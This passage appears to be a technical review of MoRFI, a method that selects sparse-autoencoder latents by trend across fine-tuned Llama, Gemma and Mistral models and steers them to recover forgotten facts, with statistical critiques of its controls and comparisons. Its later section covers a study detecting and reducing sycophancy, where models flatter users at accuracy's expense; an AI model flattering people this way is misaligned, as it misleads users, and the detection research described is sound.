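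| Genes found with | Likelihood ratio | Williams | Marcus | M | Modified M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 250 | 186 | 195 | 209 | 203 |
| SAM | 279 | 104 | 117 | 158 | 151 |
| Both | 200 | 95 | 105 | 142 | 134 |

Each test finds between 0.9% and 2.4% of the genes, similar to the share of latents that MoRFI finds. But the gene lists have an estimated error rate. If the estimates are right, about 12 of the 250 genes that the likelihood ratio test found with Benjamini–Hochberg are false positives.

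These tests also use the size of the changes, so a latent can pass them even if it fails Mann–Kendall. Latent C in the previous section, which jumps between the third and fourth conditions, has an $\bar{E}^2$ of 0.999. Only 140 of the 5,040 orders of its means (2.8%) give a value that high, so it would pass the likelihood ratio test at the 5% level.

Repeated measurements at each dose make the correction possible. Lin, Shkedy and colleagues (2007), in *Testing for Trends in Dose-Response Microarray Experiments*, tested 16,998 genes at four doses, with three samples per dose. There are 369,600 ways to assign the doses to the 12 samples, so the smallest two-sided $p$-value is about 0.000005. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, two genes with that $p$-value would be enough for a significant result, whereas Llama would need 261 latents.

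A simulation in *A response to information criterion-based clustering with order-restricted candidate profiles* compares gene selection with and without error control. About 4,000 of the 16,000 simulated genes responded. ORIOGEN, a program that controls the error rate of each test, found 3,335 of them and wrongly selected 95 others. ORICC, which has no such control, found 3,957 but wrongly selected 3,559 others, so 47% of its selections were false positives.

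However, toxicologists don't always correct every test. Auerbach (2023) describes a two-step approach proposed by the US National Toxicology Program. The first step compares the dose groups with a corrected test, and one significant gene is enough to conclude that the data contain a signal. The second step selects individual genes with a trend test and a minimum effect size. According to *Bioinformatic workflows for deriving transcriptomic points of departure* (2024), researchers commonly use a threshold of $p < 0.05$ and a change of more than 1.5-fold. MoRFI's selection is similar to the second step, except that it ranks by effect size instead of requiring a minimum, but it has no equivalent of the first step.

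### Stronger checks for a training gradient

Dimakopoulos and colleagues could add that first step without training another model. They would relabel the seven mixtures in each of the 5,040 possible orders, repeat the selection and compare the number of latents selected with the number from the real order. Using the same relabelling for every latent preserves the correlations between them. The limit on $p$-values matters much less because this is one test instead of 32,768. Orders close to the real one will also select many latents, so the $p$-value probably won't reach its minimum of 0.0004, but it could still fall well below 5%. The test assumes that noise in different mixtures is independent.

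The existing models also allow a partial replication across training lengths. If the noise at each length were independent, about 7 of Llama's latents would pass as rising by chance at two given lengths, and about 0.1 at three. But the noise is probably not independent, because all the lengths use the same seven sets of facts and may share a random seed. Agreement between lengths would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

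The most direct solution is to repeat the training with new seeds, which need not take more compute than the original experiment. The five fixed-length runs for each mixture took 150 epochs in total. Because the learning rate was constant, a single 50-epoch run with saved checkpoints would have provided all five lengths, so the same 150 epochs could have covered three runs with different seeds. However, checkpoints from a single run are not independent, which would weaken the trend test for training length.

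With repeated runs, researchers can use the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues developed for this kind of problem. Each replicate draws both the seeds and the test questions with replacement. With only one seed per mixture, the draw always returns the same model, and the method reduces to MoRFI's bootstrap. With three seeds, the bootstrap still underestimates the variance between seeds by a third on average. Shuffling the labels works better when there are few runs. Even two runs per mixture allow about 681 million assignments of labels to runs, enough that individual latents can survive a Bonferroni correction.

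A held-out gradient would test the final set directly. The researchers would select latents on one series of models, train a second series on different facts, and count how many of the selected latents trend in the same direction again. If all 160 of Llama's rising latents were accidents, only two or three should do so. However, the datasets for each series would have to be about half the original size. Llama's Unknown facts are the smallest category for five of the 12 relations, so an all-Unknown dataset with the same mix of relations already uses every Unknown fact for those five.

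None of these checks covers the SAE, whose features also depend on how it was trained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed the model's activations nearly as well, but only 29% of its features closely matched features in the reference. With 5 million tokens, only 2% did. A different SAE could therefore produce a different list of latents from the same fine-tuned models. Researchers can check this by repeating the selection with a second SAE and comparing the directions of the selected latents, since index numbers do not correspond between SAEs.

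## Checking the selected features by steering

To test whether the latents with a trend also affect the model's answers, Dimakopoulos and colleagues steer the all-Unknown model with each selected latent and count how many development questions it answers correctly. They use the version trained for 50 epochs, which is the least accurate. Steering with some single latents raises its accuracy considerably. However, the most effective steering shifts are larger than the shift fine-tuning caused, and some are in the same direction as the latent's trend, so steering doesn't simply reverse the training.

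### From hundreds of latents to ten

The researchers steer just after the middle layer and measure the average vector length $s$ on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. At a strength $\alpha$ of 0.4, the added vector is 40% of that average length.

In the first round, they steer with every candidate latent at a strength of 0.4 and keep the 40 best of those that beat the unsteered accuracy. In the second, they try 15 strengths for each, from 0.05 to 0.75, and report the ten latents with the highest accuracy at their best strength. They do this separately for rising and falling latents, and for adding and subtracting the direction, which gives four lists per model. For Llama, the first round takes 842 runs through the development questions, and the second takes up to 2,400 more.

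Testing every candidate is sensible because activation-based rankings don't reliably predict how well features steer. In one experiment, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* replaced the lower half of a top-100 set with features chosen at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 resulting sets steered better than the original.

The search can still miss useful latents and better strengths. A latent that helps at a strength of 0.1 but does harm at 0.4 never reaches the tuning stage. Mistral's best latent worked best at 0.75, the highest strength tested, so a higher strength might have worked better.

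### How much accuracy comes back

The table shows the relative gain in accuracy from the best latent in each list. The figure in brackets is the average gain across all ten latents in the list, calculated from the published results.

| Trend with Unknown share | Steering | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | add | 7.1% (3.8%) | 9.0% (6.9%) | 24.9% (11.9%) |
| Rising | subtract | 20.6% (5.0%) | 18.5% (10.5%) | 39.2% (29.0%) |
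| Falling | add | 21.7% (13.9%) | 19.0% (11.0%) | 31.2% (22.3%) |
| Falling | subtract | 33.4% (6.4%) | 11.5% (6.9%) | 39.8% (19.7%) |

The best single latent raises Llama's accuracy from 17.8 to 23.8%, Gemma's from 19.1 to 22.7% and Mistral's from 15.7 to 21.9%. For Llama, this is a net gain of about 620 correct answers out of 10,461. The best latent closes about 39% of the gap to the all-Known model for Llama, 21% for Gemma and 38% for Mistral. (One version of the paper puts Llama's all-Known accuracy at 35.5% instead of 33.3%, which would reduce its share to 34%.)

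These are large effects for a push along one direction in one layer, but gains drop off quickly in some of the lists. Among the rising latents that help Llama when subtracted, the last one listed gains 1.07%, or about 20 questions. That is the best result from 15 steering strengths, so it could easily be chance.

Choosing latents and strengths by their accuracy on the development questions usually exaggerates the gains. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore tested the best latent from each of the twelve lists on 10,481 held-out questions, at the same strengths. All twelve still raised accuracy in the models trained for 50 epochs. The average gain was 21.9% for Llama (20.7% on the development questions), 10.4% for Gemma (14.5%) and 31.3% for Mistral (33.8%). Gemma's gain shrank by more than a quarter, but overall the gains carried over well to the held-out questions.

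The researchers also steered the all-Unknown models from shorter training runs, fitting a new strength for each. Across all six training lengths, steering raised accuracy on the held-out questions for 71 of the 72 combinations of latent and model. The exception was a Gemma latent in the early-stopped model, where accuracy fell by 0.5%.

The gains were smaller after less training. Llama's latent 21682 improved the early-stopped model by 8.0% on the development questions, compared with 33.4% after 50 epochs. This could be because steering counteracts an effect of the Unknown facts, few of which early-stopped models have learned, or because it counteracts overfitting, which also grows with training. Steering the all-Known model after 50 epochs would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy rose by as much, the benefit would probably have little to do with Unknown facts.

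### What the control latents show

Dimakopoulos and colleagues compare their selected latents with ten controls. To choose them, they exclude every latent with a significant trend and take the ten whose mean activation changes least between the all-Known and all-Unknown models. They report that steering with these latents mostly lowers accuracy sharply and that any gains are much smaller than those of the top candidates. (Their figure caption for Llama describes the changes as negligible.)

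The controls make it unlikely that an arbitrary push of this size would help. They are weak evidence that the trend matters, though, because they differ from the candidates in several ways besides lacking a trend. They were chosen for changing as little as possible, and a latent that never activates on these questions has a change of exactly zero, so the rule would pick inactive latents first.

The researchers also show the best ten candidates from lists of 160 to 713 latents, but only ten controls in total, so the candidates went through a selection that the controls did not. If the effects of both groups followed the same normal distribution, the best of 261 latents (the size of Llama's falling list) would on average be about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten only about 1.5. The top candidates would therefore look better than the controls even if trends had no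 connection with steering.

A fairer control group would contain as many latents as the candidate list, with similar activity and total change but no trend, and would go through the same screening and tuning. The closest existing comparison is with rejected latents that had large changes. Most of these latents did not improve accuracy when steered at a strength of 0.4.

Random directions would be another useful control. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which part of the network kept its random initial values. The partly random versions were only 3 to 8% worse at predicting a label from five latents. A version whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points reconstructed activations about as well as a trained SAE. Good results with an SAE direction therefore don't prove that the SAE learned a meaningful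 feature.

### Which answers steering recovers

The paper's "knowledge recovered" figure ranges from 69 to 85% across the twelve best latents in one version of the paper, and from 72 to 87% in another. A table caption describes it as the fraction of lost accuracy that steering restored, but that definition doesn't fit the reported accuracies. Restoring even 69% of the lost accuracy would take Llama from 17.8% to about 28.5%, while its best latent reached only 23.8%.

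The formula in the appendix defines something else:

$$R_K = P(\text{all-Known model correct} \mid \text{steered model correct, unsteered model wrong})$$

$R_K$ is the share of newly correct answers that the all-Known model also gets right. Suppose steering corrects 1,000 answers and the all-Known model gets 700 of those questions right. $R_K$ is then 70%, even if thousands of other lost answers are still wrong. It also doesn't count answers that steering changes from right to wrong.

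A high $R_K$ is still informative if it exceeds the rate expected by chance. If the newly correct answers were a random sample of the questions that the all-Unknown Llama model gets wrong, the expected share would be at most

$$\frac{0.333}{1-0.178} = 0.41$$

This limit assumes that the two models never answer the same question correctly. If the all-Known model correctly answers every question that the all-Unknown model does, the share drops to 19%. (With the all-Known model's higher accuracy of 35.5%, the limit rises to 43%.) Llama's reported values are well above this range, so steering mostly recovers answers that the all-Known model can also give.

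This could be because steering restores access to particular facts, or because both models do well on the same easy questions. Many of the recovered answers are about which country a place is in, what its capital is, or which country a work comes from. With Llama's latent 21682, these three relations account for at least 49% of the newly correct answers, compared with 27% of the training pool. Countries are fairly easy to guess, so steering that made the model name common countries more often would correct some answers without restoring access to any particular fact. The all-Known model might get many of the same questions right.

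The latents' labels are consistent with this possibility. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, associates Llama's latent 10007 with geographic locations and regions, and latent 20649 with locations, cities and countries. Adding the first or subtracting the second helps. Researchers could test for guessing by comparing how often the model answers with each country, correctly or not, before and after steering.

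### When pushing further along the trend helps

If a latent rises as the share of Unknown facts grows and accuracy falls, subtracting it should help, while a falling latent should help when added. The averages in the table support this prediction in all three models. Among rising latents, the ten that work best when subtracted give a larger average gain than the ten that work best when added, and the reverse is true for falling latents. The direction of the trend therefore seems somewhat useful for predicting which intervention will work.

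The direction of an individual latent's trend does not reliably show which way to steer it. In Llama and Mistral, the largest accuracy gains come from subtracting a latent that already becomes less active as the share of Unknown facts rises. Llama's latent 21682 is less active in the all-Unknown model than in the all-Known model, yet reducing it further raises accuracy more than any other intervention. The fall in this latent is therefore unlikely to have caused the errors, and may have partly compensated for them.

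Subtraction can also do more than turn a feature off. An SAE latent's activation can't fall below zero, but a researcher can keep subtracting its direction past that point, which moves the residual vector into a region where other features may respond. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind chatbot personas, recommends steering in both directions because adding and subtracting a feature can have seemingly unrelated effects. For example, subtracting some of its narrative features brought out the Assistant persona. Latent 21682 may therefore help for a reason unrelated to what normally activates it.

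However, the sign of the steering matters. None of the 120 latents in the twelve lists is listed as helping both when added and when subtracted. If accuracy rose only because a large disturbance disrupted a faulty behavior, some latents should help in both directions.

Dimakopoulos and colleagues conclude that subtracting latents mostly works better than adding them. Part of their comparison is wrong, because it takes the best addition results for Gemma and Mistral from the rising latents only. When falling latents are included, Gemma's best result comes from addition (19.0%, against 18.5% for subtraction), and Mistral's best addition result is 31.2%, not 24.9%. Subtraction still gives the largest gain in Llama and Mistral.

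The lists for training length provide another test. They share five latents with the Unknown-share lists in Gemma and six in Mistral. Five of these 11 trend in opposite directions along the two variables, as do the four Llama latents, for a total of nine. For example, Gemma's latent 5105 falls with the share of Unknown facts and rises with training length, and adding it raises accuracy by 19.0%. The helpful intervention is necessarily the same for both variables because the researchers steer the same model each time. Choosing interventions by the direction of the trend would therefore have led to opposite choices for these nine latents, depending on which variable the researchers studied.

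This also makes the overlap weaker evidence of a shared signal. Both searches favor latents that improve the same model, so an effective latent will appear in both if it passes both trend tests.

### Reversing the whole shift

The prediction works better when the researchers combine all the latents. They multiply each latent's total change $\Delta_k$ by its direction and add up the results:

$$v = \sum_k \Delta_k\,\Phi_k$$

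This vector approximates the average shift from the all-Known to the all-Unknown model. Subtracting it raised accuracy in all three models, and adding it lowered accuracy. This is the paper's most direct evidence that the shift itself reduces accuracy.

The best single latents mostly produced larger gains than subtracting the whole shift. Dimakopoulos and colleagues infer that a few latents contain most of the relevant signal and that the rest dilute or oppose it. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the single latents because they are the best of hundreds of candidates, while the whole shift is one direction calculated in advance.

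The effective latents may also have more in common than the paper suggests. Their cosine similarity within groups is about 0.3, which the paper calls low, concluding that they span a distributed subspace. But two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016. If ten directions all have a similarity of 0.3 with one another, each has a similarity of about 0.61 with their average. Steering with that average would show whether the latents work through one common direction. If the average helped more than any of the ten latents, their separate labels would explain less of the effect.

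### Pushes larger than the training shift

In Llama, the average middle-layer vectors of the all-Known and all-Unknown models are 2.03 units apart. The best steering push for latent 21682 is 7.78 units long, almost four times that distance. For all twelve of the best latents, the best push is longer than the shift produced by training, by factors of 1.9 to 4.1. The ratio is even higher along the latent's own direction, because only part of the training shift lies in any one direction.

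The steered model therefore doesn't return to the state of the all-Known model. Subtracting a rising latent leaves that latent well below its all-Known level, and adding a falling one leaves it well above. Dimakopoulos and colleagues suggest that the model tolerates a range of changes at the middle layer and that later layers correct for imprecise ones. They also speculate that the states from which the model can recall facts form a curved surface, and that some latents happen to follow it closely. They have not tested this, and they leave measuring the overshoot directly to future work.

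The paper attributes the size of the pushes to the scale $s$, which comes from Alpaca rather than the development questions. The scale can't fully explain their size, because changing it would change the number assigned to each strength, but the search would still choose the length that gives the highest accuracy. The search included pushes about a quarter as long as the training shift, and longer ones gave higher accuracy for these twelve latents.

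The first round may contribute more to the overshoot. A strength of 0.4 is already about twice the training shift in all three models, so this round removes latents that work only at lower strengths. At least one of the remaining latents, Llama's 10405, works without overshooting. It works best at a strength of 0.15 (about 1.7 units), where it still raises accuracy by 11.6%.

Steering often has an optimal strength, beyond which the benefit declines. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why with a simplified model in which steering changes the score of each token in proportion to $\alpha$. If token $z$ has output vector $w_z$ and the steering vector is $v$, the token's probability $p_z$ changes as follows:

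$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_z(\alpha) = w_z\cdot v - \sum_y p_y(\alpha)\,w_y\cdot v$$

The first term is constant. The second is an average over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and it grows because steering shifts probability towards the tokens that $v$ favours most. The probability of a token that $v$ favours only moderately therefore rises at first, peaks when the two terms are equal, and then falls. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same pattern.

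Dimakopoulos and colleagues' accuracy curves for the early-stopped models also have a single smooth peak. This is reassuring about the measurements, but steering along any direction that makes correct answers more likely could produce a similar curve, even if fine-tuning never changed that direction.

One version of the MoRFI paper concludes from the steering results that forgetting reflects "disrupted access, not erasure". This is reasonable for some facts. The steering vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain hundreds of different answers, and any recovered answers that aren't guesses must still be in the model's weights. But steering with the best latent leaves 61 to 79% of the accuracy gap unrecovered, and the experiment can't show whether the remaining facts are inaccessible or gone. The results support a narrower claim, that steering along certain directions makes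 a damaged model answer more questions correctly.

### How far to trust SAE interventions

Other research from 2026 helps explain why a trend doesn't determine which push will work. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that statistics from a model's ordinary activations do not in general determine the effect of changing them, or even whether it will be positive or negative. Let $F(x)$ be the model's output for activation $x$, and let $x_1$ be one activation that occurs naturally. Now imagine a second model:

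$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x_1)$$

If $\zeta$ is perpendicular to every difference between natural activations, the two models give the same output on every ordinary prompt, so no score based on ordinary prompts can distinguish them. But an intervention that adds $u$ changes the second model's output by an extra $u\cdot\zeta$, which can be any number when $u$ leaves the range of natural variation. A trend test uses activations from several fine-tuned models, but it has the same limitation because it doesn't measure how the later layers respond to an intervention.

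The solution that Guo and colleagues propose is to use the model's gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. One backward pass per prompt gives an estimate for every latent. In four combinations of model and SAE, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, they set single latents to zero and checked whether the correct answer became more or less likely. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases with any effect, compared with 17 to 35% for a linear probe fitted to activations. (The probe often predicted no change at all, which counted as an error.)

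This would add little compute to MoRFI. A backward pass for each of the 10,461 development questions would give rough estimates of the steering effects for all 32,768 Llama latents, including those that the trend test rejects. The estimates would be less reliable for strong steering. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the actual effect usually differed from the estimate by more than half the estimate's size. Researchers would still have to steer with the most promising latents to measure their effects.

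A latent's average effect can also hide large differences between prompts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared how the scores of the possible next tokens changed. Few features consistently changed the scores along one direction. Features linked to facts about cities and countries had more consistent effects than those involved in copying or following rules, but their effects still usually spanned several directions. The MoRFI latents that help with countries may also work differently from one question to another.

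In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested 300 features in each of four models. The Llama 3.1 8B experiment used an SAE from the same collection as MoRFI's, trained on the neighbouring layer. Duan measured how consistently each feature changed the output and how much it disturbed other features, then tried to predict both from statistics available before steering. In Llama, the predictions helped find features that disturbed others less, but not ones with more consistent effects. A similar test on the MoRFI latents would show what else changes when the model answers more questions about countries correctly, since the accuracy results alone cannot rule out harm to other abilities.

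Steering can also give only partial control over a behaviour. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) reports that behaviour suppressed through SAE features could return while those features stayed close to their suppressed values. So even if a latent affects recall, the model may also recall facts through other routes.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAE steering comes close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, on the AxBench benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. This suggests that some of the poor results in earlier work came from choosing the wrong features. MoRFI's second stage is also supervised, because it chooses latents by how much they improve the answers, and may account for some of the method's success.

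## Trend selection and contrast compared directly

Two studies directly compare trend selection with contrast. Dimakopoulos and colleagues compare them across different shares of Unknown facts. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, use a scale of increasingly flattering answers from a single model. Both studies report an advantage for trend selection, but both comparisons put contrast at a disadvantage.

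### Two lists from the same models

Dimakopoulos and colleagues ranked every latent by its difference in means between the all-Known and all-Unknown models. They kept as many top latents from each ranking as MoRFI had selected, so the two lists were equally long.

| Latents | Length of each list | On both lists | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rising | 160 | 28 | 18% |
| Llama, falling | 261 | 65 | 25% |
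| Gemma, rising | 713 | 293 | 41% |
| Gemma, falling | 463 | 172 | 37% |
| Mistral, rising | 642 | 199 | 31% |
| Mistral, falling | 611 | 198 | 32% |

Two unrelated lists of 160 latents from Llama's dictionary would share about one latent, so the methods agree far more than they would by chance. They still disagree about most of the latents they select.

### Steering with the rejected latents

To test whether MoRFI was right to reject latents with large changes, the researchers took the forty highest-ranked rejected latents from each contrast list. They steered the all-Unknown model with each latent at a strength of 0.4, once adding its direction and once subtracting it, for a total of 240 latents and 480 tests. Accuracy rose in 11% of the tests for Llama, 24% for Gemma and 33% for Mistral.

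The share of useful latents may be higher than these figures, because each latent counts twice, once when added and once when subtracted. If no latent helped in both directions, 21% of the Llama latents, 49% of the Gemma latents and 65% of the Mistral latents helped in one.

The table gives relative changes in accuracy, all at a strength of 0.4.

| Model | Trend | Steering | Rejects that helped | Average of all 40 | Best reject | MoRFI's best |
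|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Rising | add | 6 | −10.3% | +7.3% | +7.2% |
| Llama | Rising | subtract | 5 | −7.3% | +17.2% | +20.5% |
| Llama | Falling | add | 4 | −10.3% | +5.2% | +19.2% |
| Llama | Falling | subtract | 2 | −7.0% | +4.8% | +27.6% |
| Gemma | Rising | add | 10 | −2.1% | +2.9% | +4.6% |
| Gemma | Rising | subtract | 11 | −1.7% | +5.3% | +13.9% |
| Gemma | Falling | add | 11 | −1.9% | +3.7% | +17.9% |
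| Gemma | Falling | subtract | 7 | −2.5% | +3.3% | +10.5% |
| Mistral | Rising | add | 6 | −10.2% | +8.1% | +16.0% |
| Mistral | Rising | subtract | 18 | +0.1% | +20.8% | +35.4% |
| Mistral | Falling | add | 13 | −4.8% | +10.2% | +26.7% |
| Mistral | Falling | subtract | 15 | −2.7% | +7.4% | +13.0% |

MoRFI's best latent does better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The other is practically a tie, since the difference is 0.1% of Llama's correct answers, or about two questions.

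### The best of hundreds against the best of forty

MoRFI's winners came from lists of 160 to 713 latents, but each comparison included only forty rejects. If the two groups were equally good, the best latent would come from MoRFI's list with probability $k/(k+40)$, where $k$ is the length of that list. This is 80% for Llama's rising latents and 95% for Gemma's. Adding up the probabilities for all twelve comparisons gives 10.8 expected wins, so 11 wins are almost no evidence that MoRFI's latents are better. (The true expectation is slightly lower, because the researchers chose MoRFI's winners by their accuracy after tuning, and another candidate may have done better at 0.4.)

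The size of some of the wins is more convincing. When the researchers added Gemma's falling latents, the rejected ones lowered accuracy by 1.9% on average, and the best of them raised it by 3.7%. If the effects followed a normal distribution, the best of 463 such latents would raise accuracy by about 6%, whereas MoRFI's best raised it by 17.9%.

The comparison looks different for Llama's rising latents. Five of the rejected latents improved accuracy when subtracted, by 8.7% on average. The five best of MoRFI's 160 candidates improved it by 8.4% on average, even after tuning. The best rejected latent improved accuracy by 17.2% without tuning, which would rank it second on MoRFI's list for that intervention.

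The test also left out some of the best latents on the contrast lists. Seven of the twelve latents that top MoRFI's lists are also on the contrast lists, and three of the five missing ones are Gemma's. To test the contrast lists, the researchers steered only with latents that MoRFI had rejected, so the seven shared latents counted only for MoRFI. Anyone who screened the full contrast lists in the same way would almost certainly have found these seven or something better.

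Among latents that trend, those with large changes even seem more likely to be among the best. If the size of the change made no difference, the overlaps in the first table imply that 3.7 of the twelve best latents would be on the contrast lists on average, and seven or more would be there only about 4% of the time. So it would make sense to screen the trending latents with the largest changes first.

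Dimakopoulos and colleagues steered with all 2,850 of MoRFI's candidates in both directions at a strength of 0.4, but they don't report how many improved accuracy. Without that success rate, we can't tell whether 11, 24 and 33% are low. Their twelve lists of ten imply at least 120 successes in 5,700 tests, or 2%, and the true rate could be much higher. It doesn't seem to be high in every case, since only four of the falling latents they selected by training length in Llama helped when subtracted.

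### What an equal test needs

Much of the effectiveness of a method like MoRFI comes from screening, so contrast needs the same screening. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) split a steering vector into simpler directions. They also treat filtering as part of their method, because some of the raw directions capture only noise or subtle changes of style.

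Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, come closer to an equal test. Their method needs neither a second model nor a contrasting dataset. It correlates each latent's activation, measured while the model writes its answer, with whether the answer is correct. The most selective version then keeps only the latents that improve results when amplified. For comparison, the researchers adapted competing selection rules to use the same activations, and all of those rules improved.

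The remaining differences were often small. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Gemma 2 2B scored 52.2% unsteered and 55.5% when steered with latents chosen by correlation. It scored 55.1% with a difference-in-means vector and 55.0% with a rule based on mutual information. Results varied by 0.6 to 1.0 points between random seeds. Cho and colleagues ran controls with shuffled labels and random features, and they report that the gains depend on the correlation and don't come from steering alone.

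An equal test should also consider other versions of contrast, since a raw difference in means favours latents with large activations. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a score that divides by the variance $V_k$ of the latent's activation in each state:

$$s_k = \frac{|m_k(A) - m_k(B)|}{V_k(A) + V_k(B)}$$

This overcorrects. If all of a latent's activations double, the difference doubles but the variances quadruple, so the score halves, whereas Cohen's $d$ would stay the same.

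No score is best for everything, though. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tested four scores on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B. The raw difference in means was best at reducing toxic text in both models. For changing sentiment, mutual information was best in Llama and worst in Gemma. The raw difference in means is therefore a reasonable baseline for MoRFI, but it shouldn't be the only one.

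To compare MoRFI and contrast fairly, researchers would draw the same number of latents, perhaps 100, from the full MoRFI list, the full contrast list and a set of random latents with similar activity. Latents on both lists would count for both methods. The researchers would screen and tune every group in the same way, then measure the best latents on held-out questions. They should report the share of latents that help, the average effect, and how the best result improves as they steer with more latents. The better method may depend on whether someone can test only 20 latents or 500.

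### Grading the answers instead of the training

Bohacek and colleagues apply a gradient to text, without training any models. They study sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please users at the expense of accuracy. They give the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B a user's self-description and an opinion question, and ask for a neutral answer. The model then rewrites this answer three times, making it more sycophantic each time. In a separate series, it starts again from the neutral answer and makes it more dismissive three times. This gives seven levels, from −3 (most dismissive) to +3 (most sycophantic).

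For each latent, they compute the mean activation $m(\ell)$ at every level $\ell$. They keep the latent if it never falls along one half of the scale:

$$m(0) \le m(1) \le m(2) \le m(3) \quad\text{or}\quad m(0) \le m(-1) \le m(-2) \le m(-3)$$

This rule is much looser than MoRFI's. Four means in random order satisfy one half of it once in 24 times, and each latent has two chances, so 7.9% of latents with random means would pass. That would be about 5,200 accidental passes if all 65,536 of the SAE's latents were active. As written, the rule also accepts a latent that never activates, because four zeros satisfy it. Such latents don't affect the later steps, because they have no activation to remove, but they would inflate any count of selected latents.

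Bohacek and colleagues tested the individual dimensions of the residual stream at 11 layers and found that 30 to 36% of them had monotonic means across the scale. The rewriting probably changes so much about the text that much of the model's activity changes with it. Single dimensions rarely correspond to distinct features, so a steady trend is weak evidence that a latent does. This casts doubt on the paper's argument that a poorly separated feature is unlikely to change steadily across the levels and so should fail the filter.

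### Detecting and reducing sycophancy

Bohacek and colleagues first used the selected latents for detection. They trained two kinds of simple classifier, logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), to label answers as dismissive, neutral or sycophantic. They tested the classifiers on the original dataset and on three new topics.

| Test set | Logistic regression, all latents | Logistic regression, selected latents | SVM, all latents | SVM, selected latents |
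|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 98.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% | 98.3% |
| Policy outside the US | 90.0% | 96.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Office life | 96.7% | 95.0% | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Culture | 90.0% | 95.0% | 91.7% | 98.3% |

With the SVM, the selected latents score 98.3 to 100% and beat the full set on every topic. With logistic regression, the full set is slightly better on the original dataset and on office life. Each new topic has only 20 scenarios, or 60 answers, so one answer changes the score by 1.7 points. Across the three new topics, selection raises the number of correct classifications from 166 to 172 out of 180 with logistic regression, and from 164 to 178 with the SVM.

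Selection therefore seems to help the classifiers with unfamiliar topics. However, the baseline that the paper calls "contrastive" uses every latent, so the experiment compares trend selection with no selection. Removing most of the inputs can reduce overfitting by itself. A two-state rule that kept the same number of latents might have worked just as well.

The steering experiment includes both trend-selected and contrast-selected latents. Another language model checks each answer for three signs of sycophancy, and the score is the fraction it finds, so lower is better. Setting the trend-selected latents to zero gave an average score of 0.33. Steering with the contrast-selected latents gave 0.45 or 0.47, depending on the type of steering.

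The 0.33 is the best of ten configurations, which range up to 0.48 and average 0.40. Each configuration's score is an average over only 50 scenarios, with a standard error of about 0.03 if the published spreads are standard deviations across scenarios. Even if all ten configurations were equally good, chance could bring the best score down to about 0.36. The average advantage over contrast is 0.06, about half the advantage in the headline figures. Nine of the ten configurations still score below both contrast results, but this is modest evidence for trend selection because the ten share many latents and probably the same scenarios.

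### Flattery without agreement

Bohacek and colleagues also checked what the selected latents respond to. They asked a language model to rate 175 answers on seven attributes, then correlated each rating with the latents' total activation. The correlation was 0.75 for overt flattery and 0.71 for over-eagerness, but only 0.03 each for conforming to the user's beliefs and failing to correct false assumptions. These last two correlations were no higher than those for random latents.

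The ratings at each level explain why. On a scale from 0 to 4, flattery rose from 1.2 in the neutral answers to 4.0 at level +1 and stayed there. Belief conformity fell from 1.56 in the neutral answers to 0.96 at levels +2 and +3. The instructions were to add praise and enthusiasm while keeping the core information, so the rewritten answers contained extravagant compliments but no more agreement. A trend test can find only what its gradient varies, so these latents are of little use to a developer whose main concern is a model that endorses false beliefs, even though the scale is labelled "sycophancy".

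Answer length is another problem, because it falls steadily from level 0 towards either end of the scale, and the selection rule uses one half of the scale at a time. From level 0 to level +3, the average answer shrinks from 454 to 431, 394 and 370 tokens. Towards level −3, it shrinks to 412, 396 and 351. Bohacek and colleagues point out that length doesn't rise steadily across all seven levels, and they treat this as evidence that the scale changes behaviour more than style. A latent that is sensitive to length could still pass the rule in both halves. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of weakness in contrast, where features responded to the words that accompany reasoning.

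Rating every level on several attributes, as this study did, is useful for any gradient, but it would be more useful before selecting features than after. The researchers could then have rewritten the instructions until agreement rose as well, or built separate scales for flattery and agreement.

### Choosing between two states, repeated ends and a gradient

The right design depends mainly on whether the researcher wants to control a behaviour, show that training changed a latent, or learn how the latent changes across levels of the training variable.

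| Design | New fine-tuning runs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | none to two | finding candidates for steering | one unusual run can distort the ranking |
| Repeated ends | eight or more | establishing that two kinds of training differ in their effect on a latent | nothing about the levels in between |
| Gradient with repeated ends | nine or more | finding thresholds, plateaus and reversals | cost, and weak evidence per latent |

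Comparing two models is a sensible start when the behaviour is known, the effect is large and the researcher can steer with several hundred candidate features. If the first result is unclear, the two models can still be used as the ends of a larger series.

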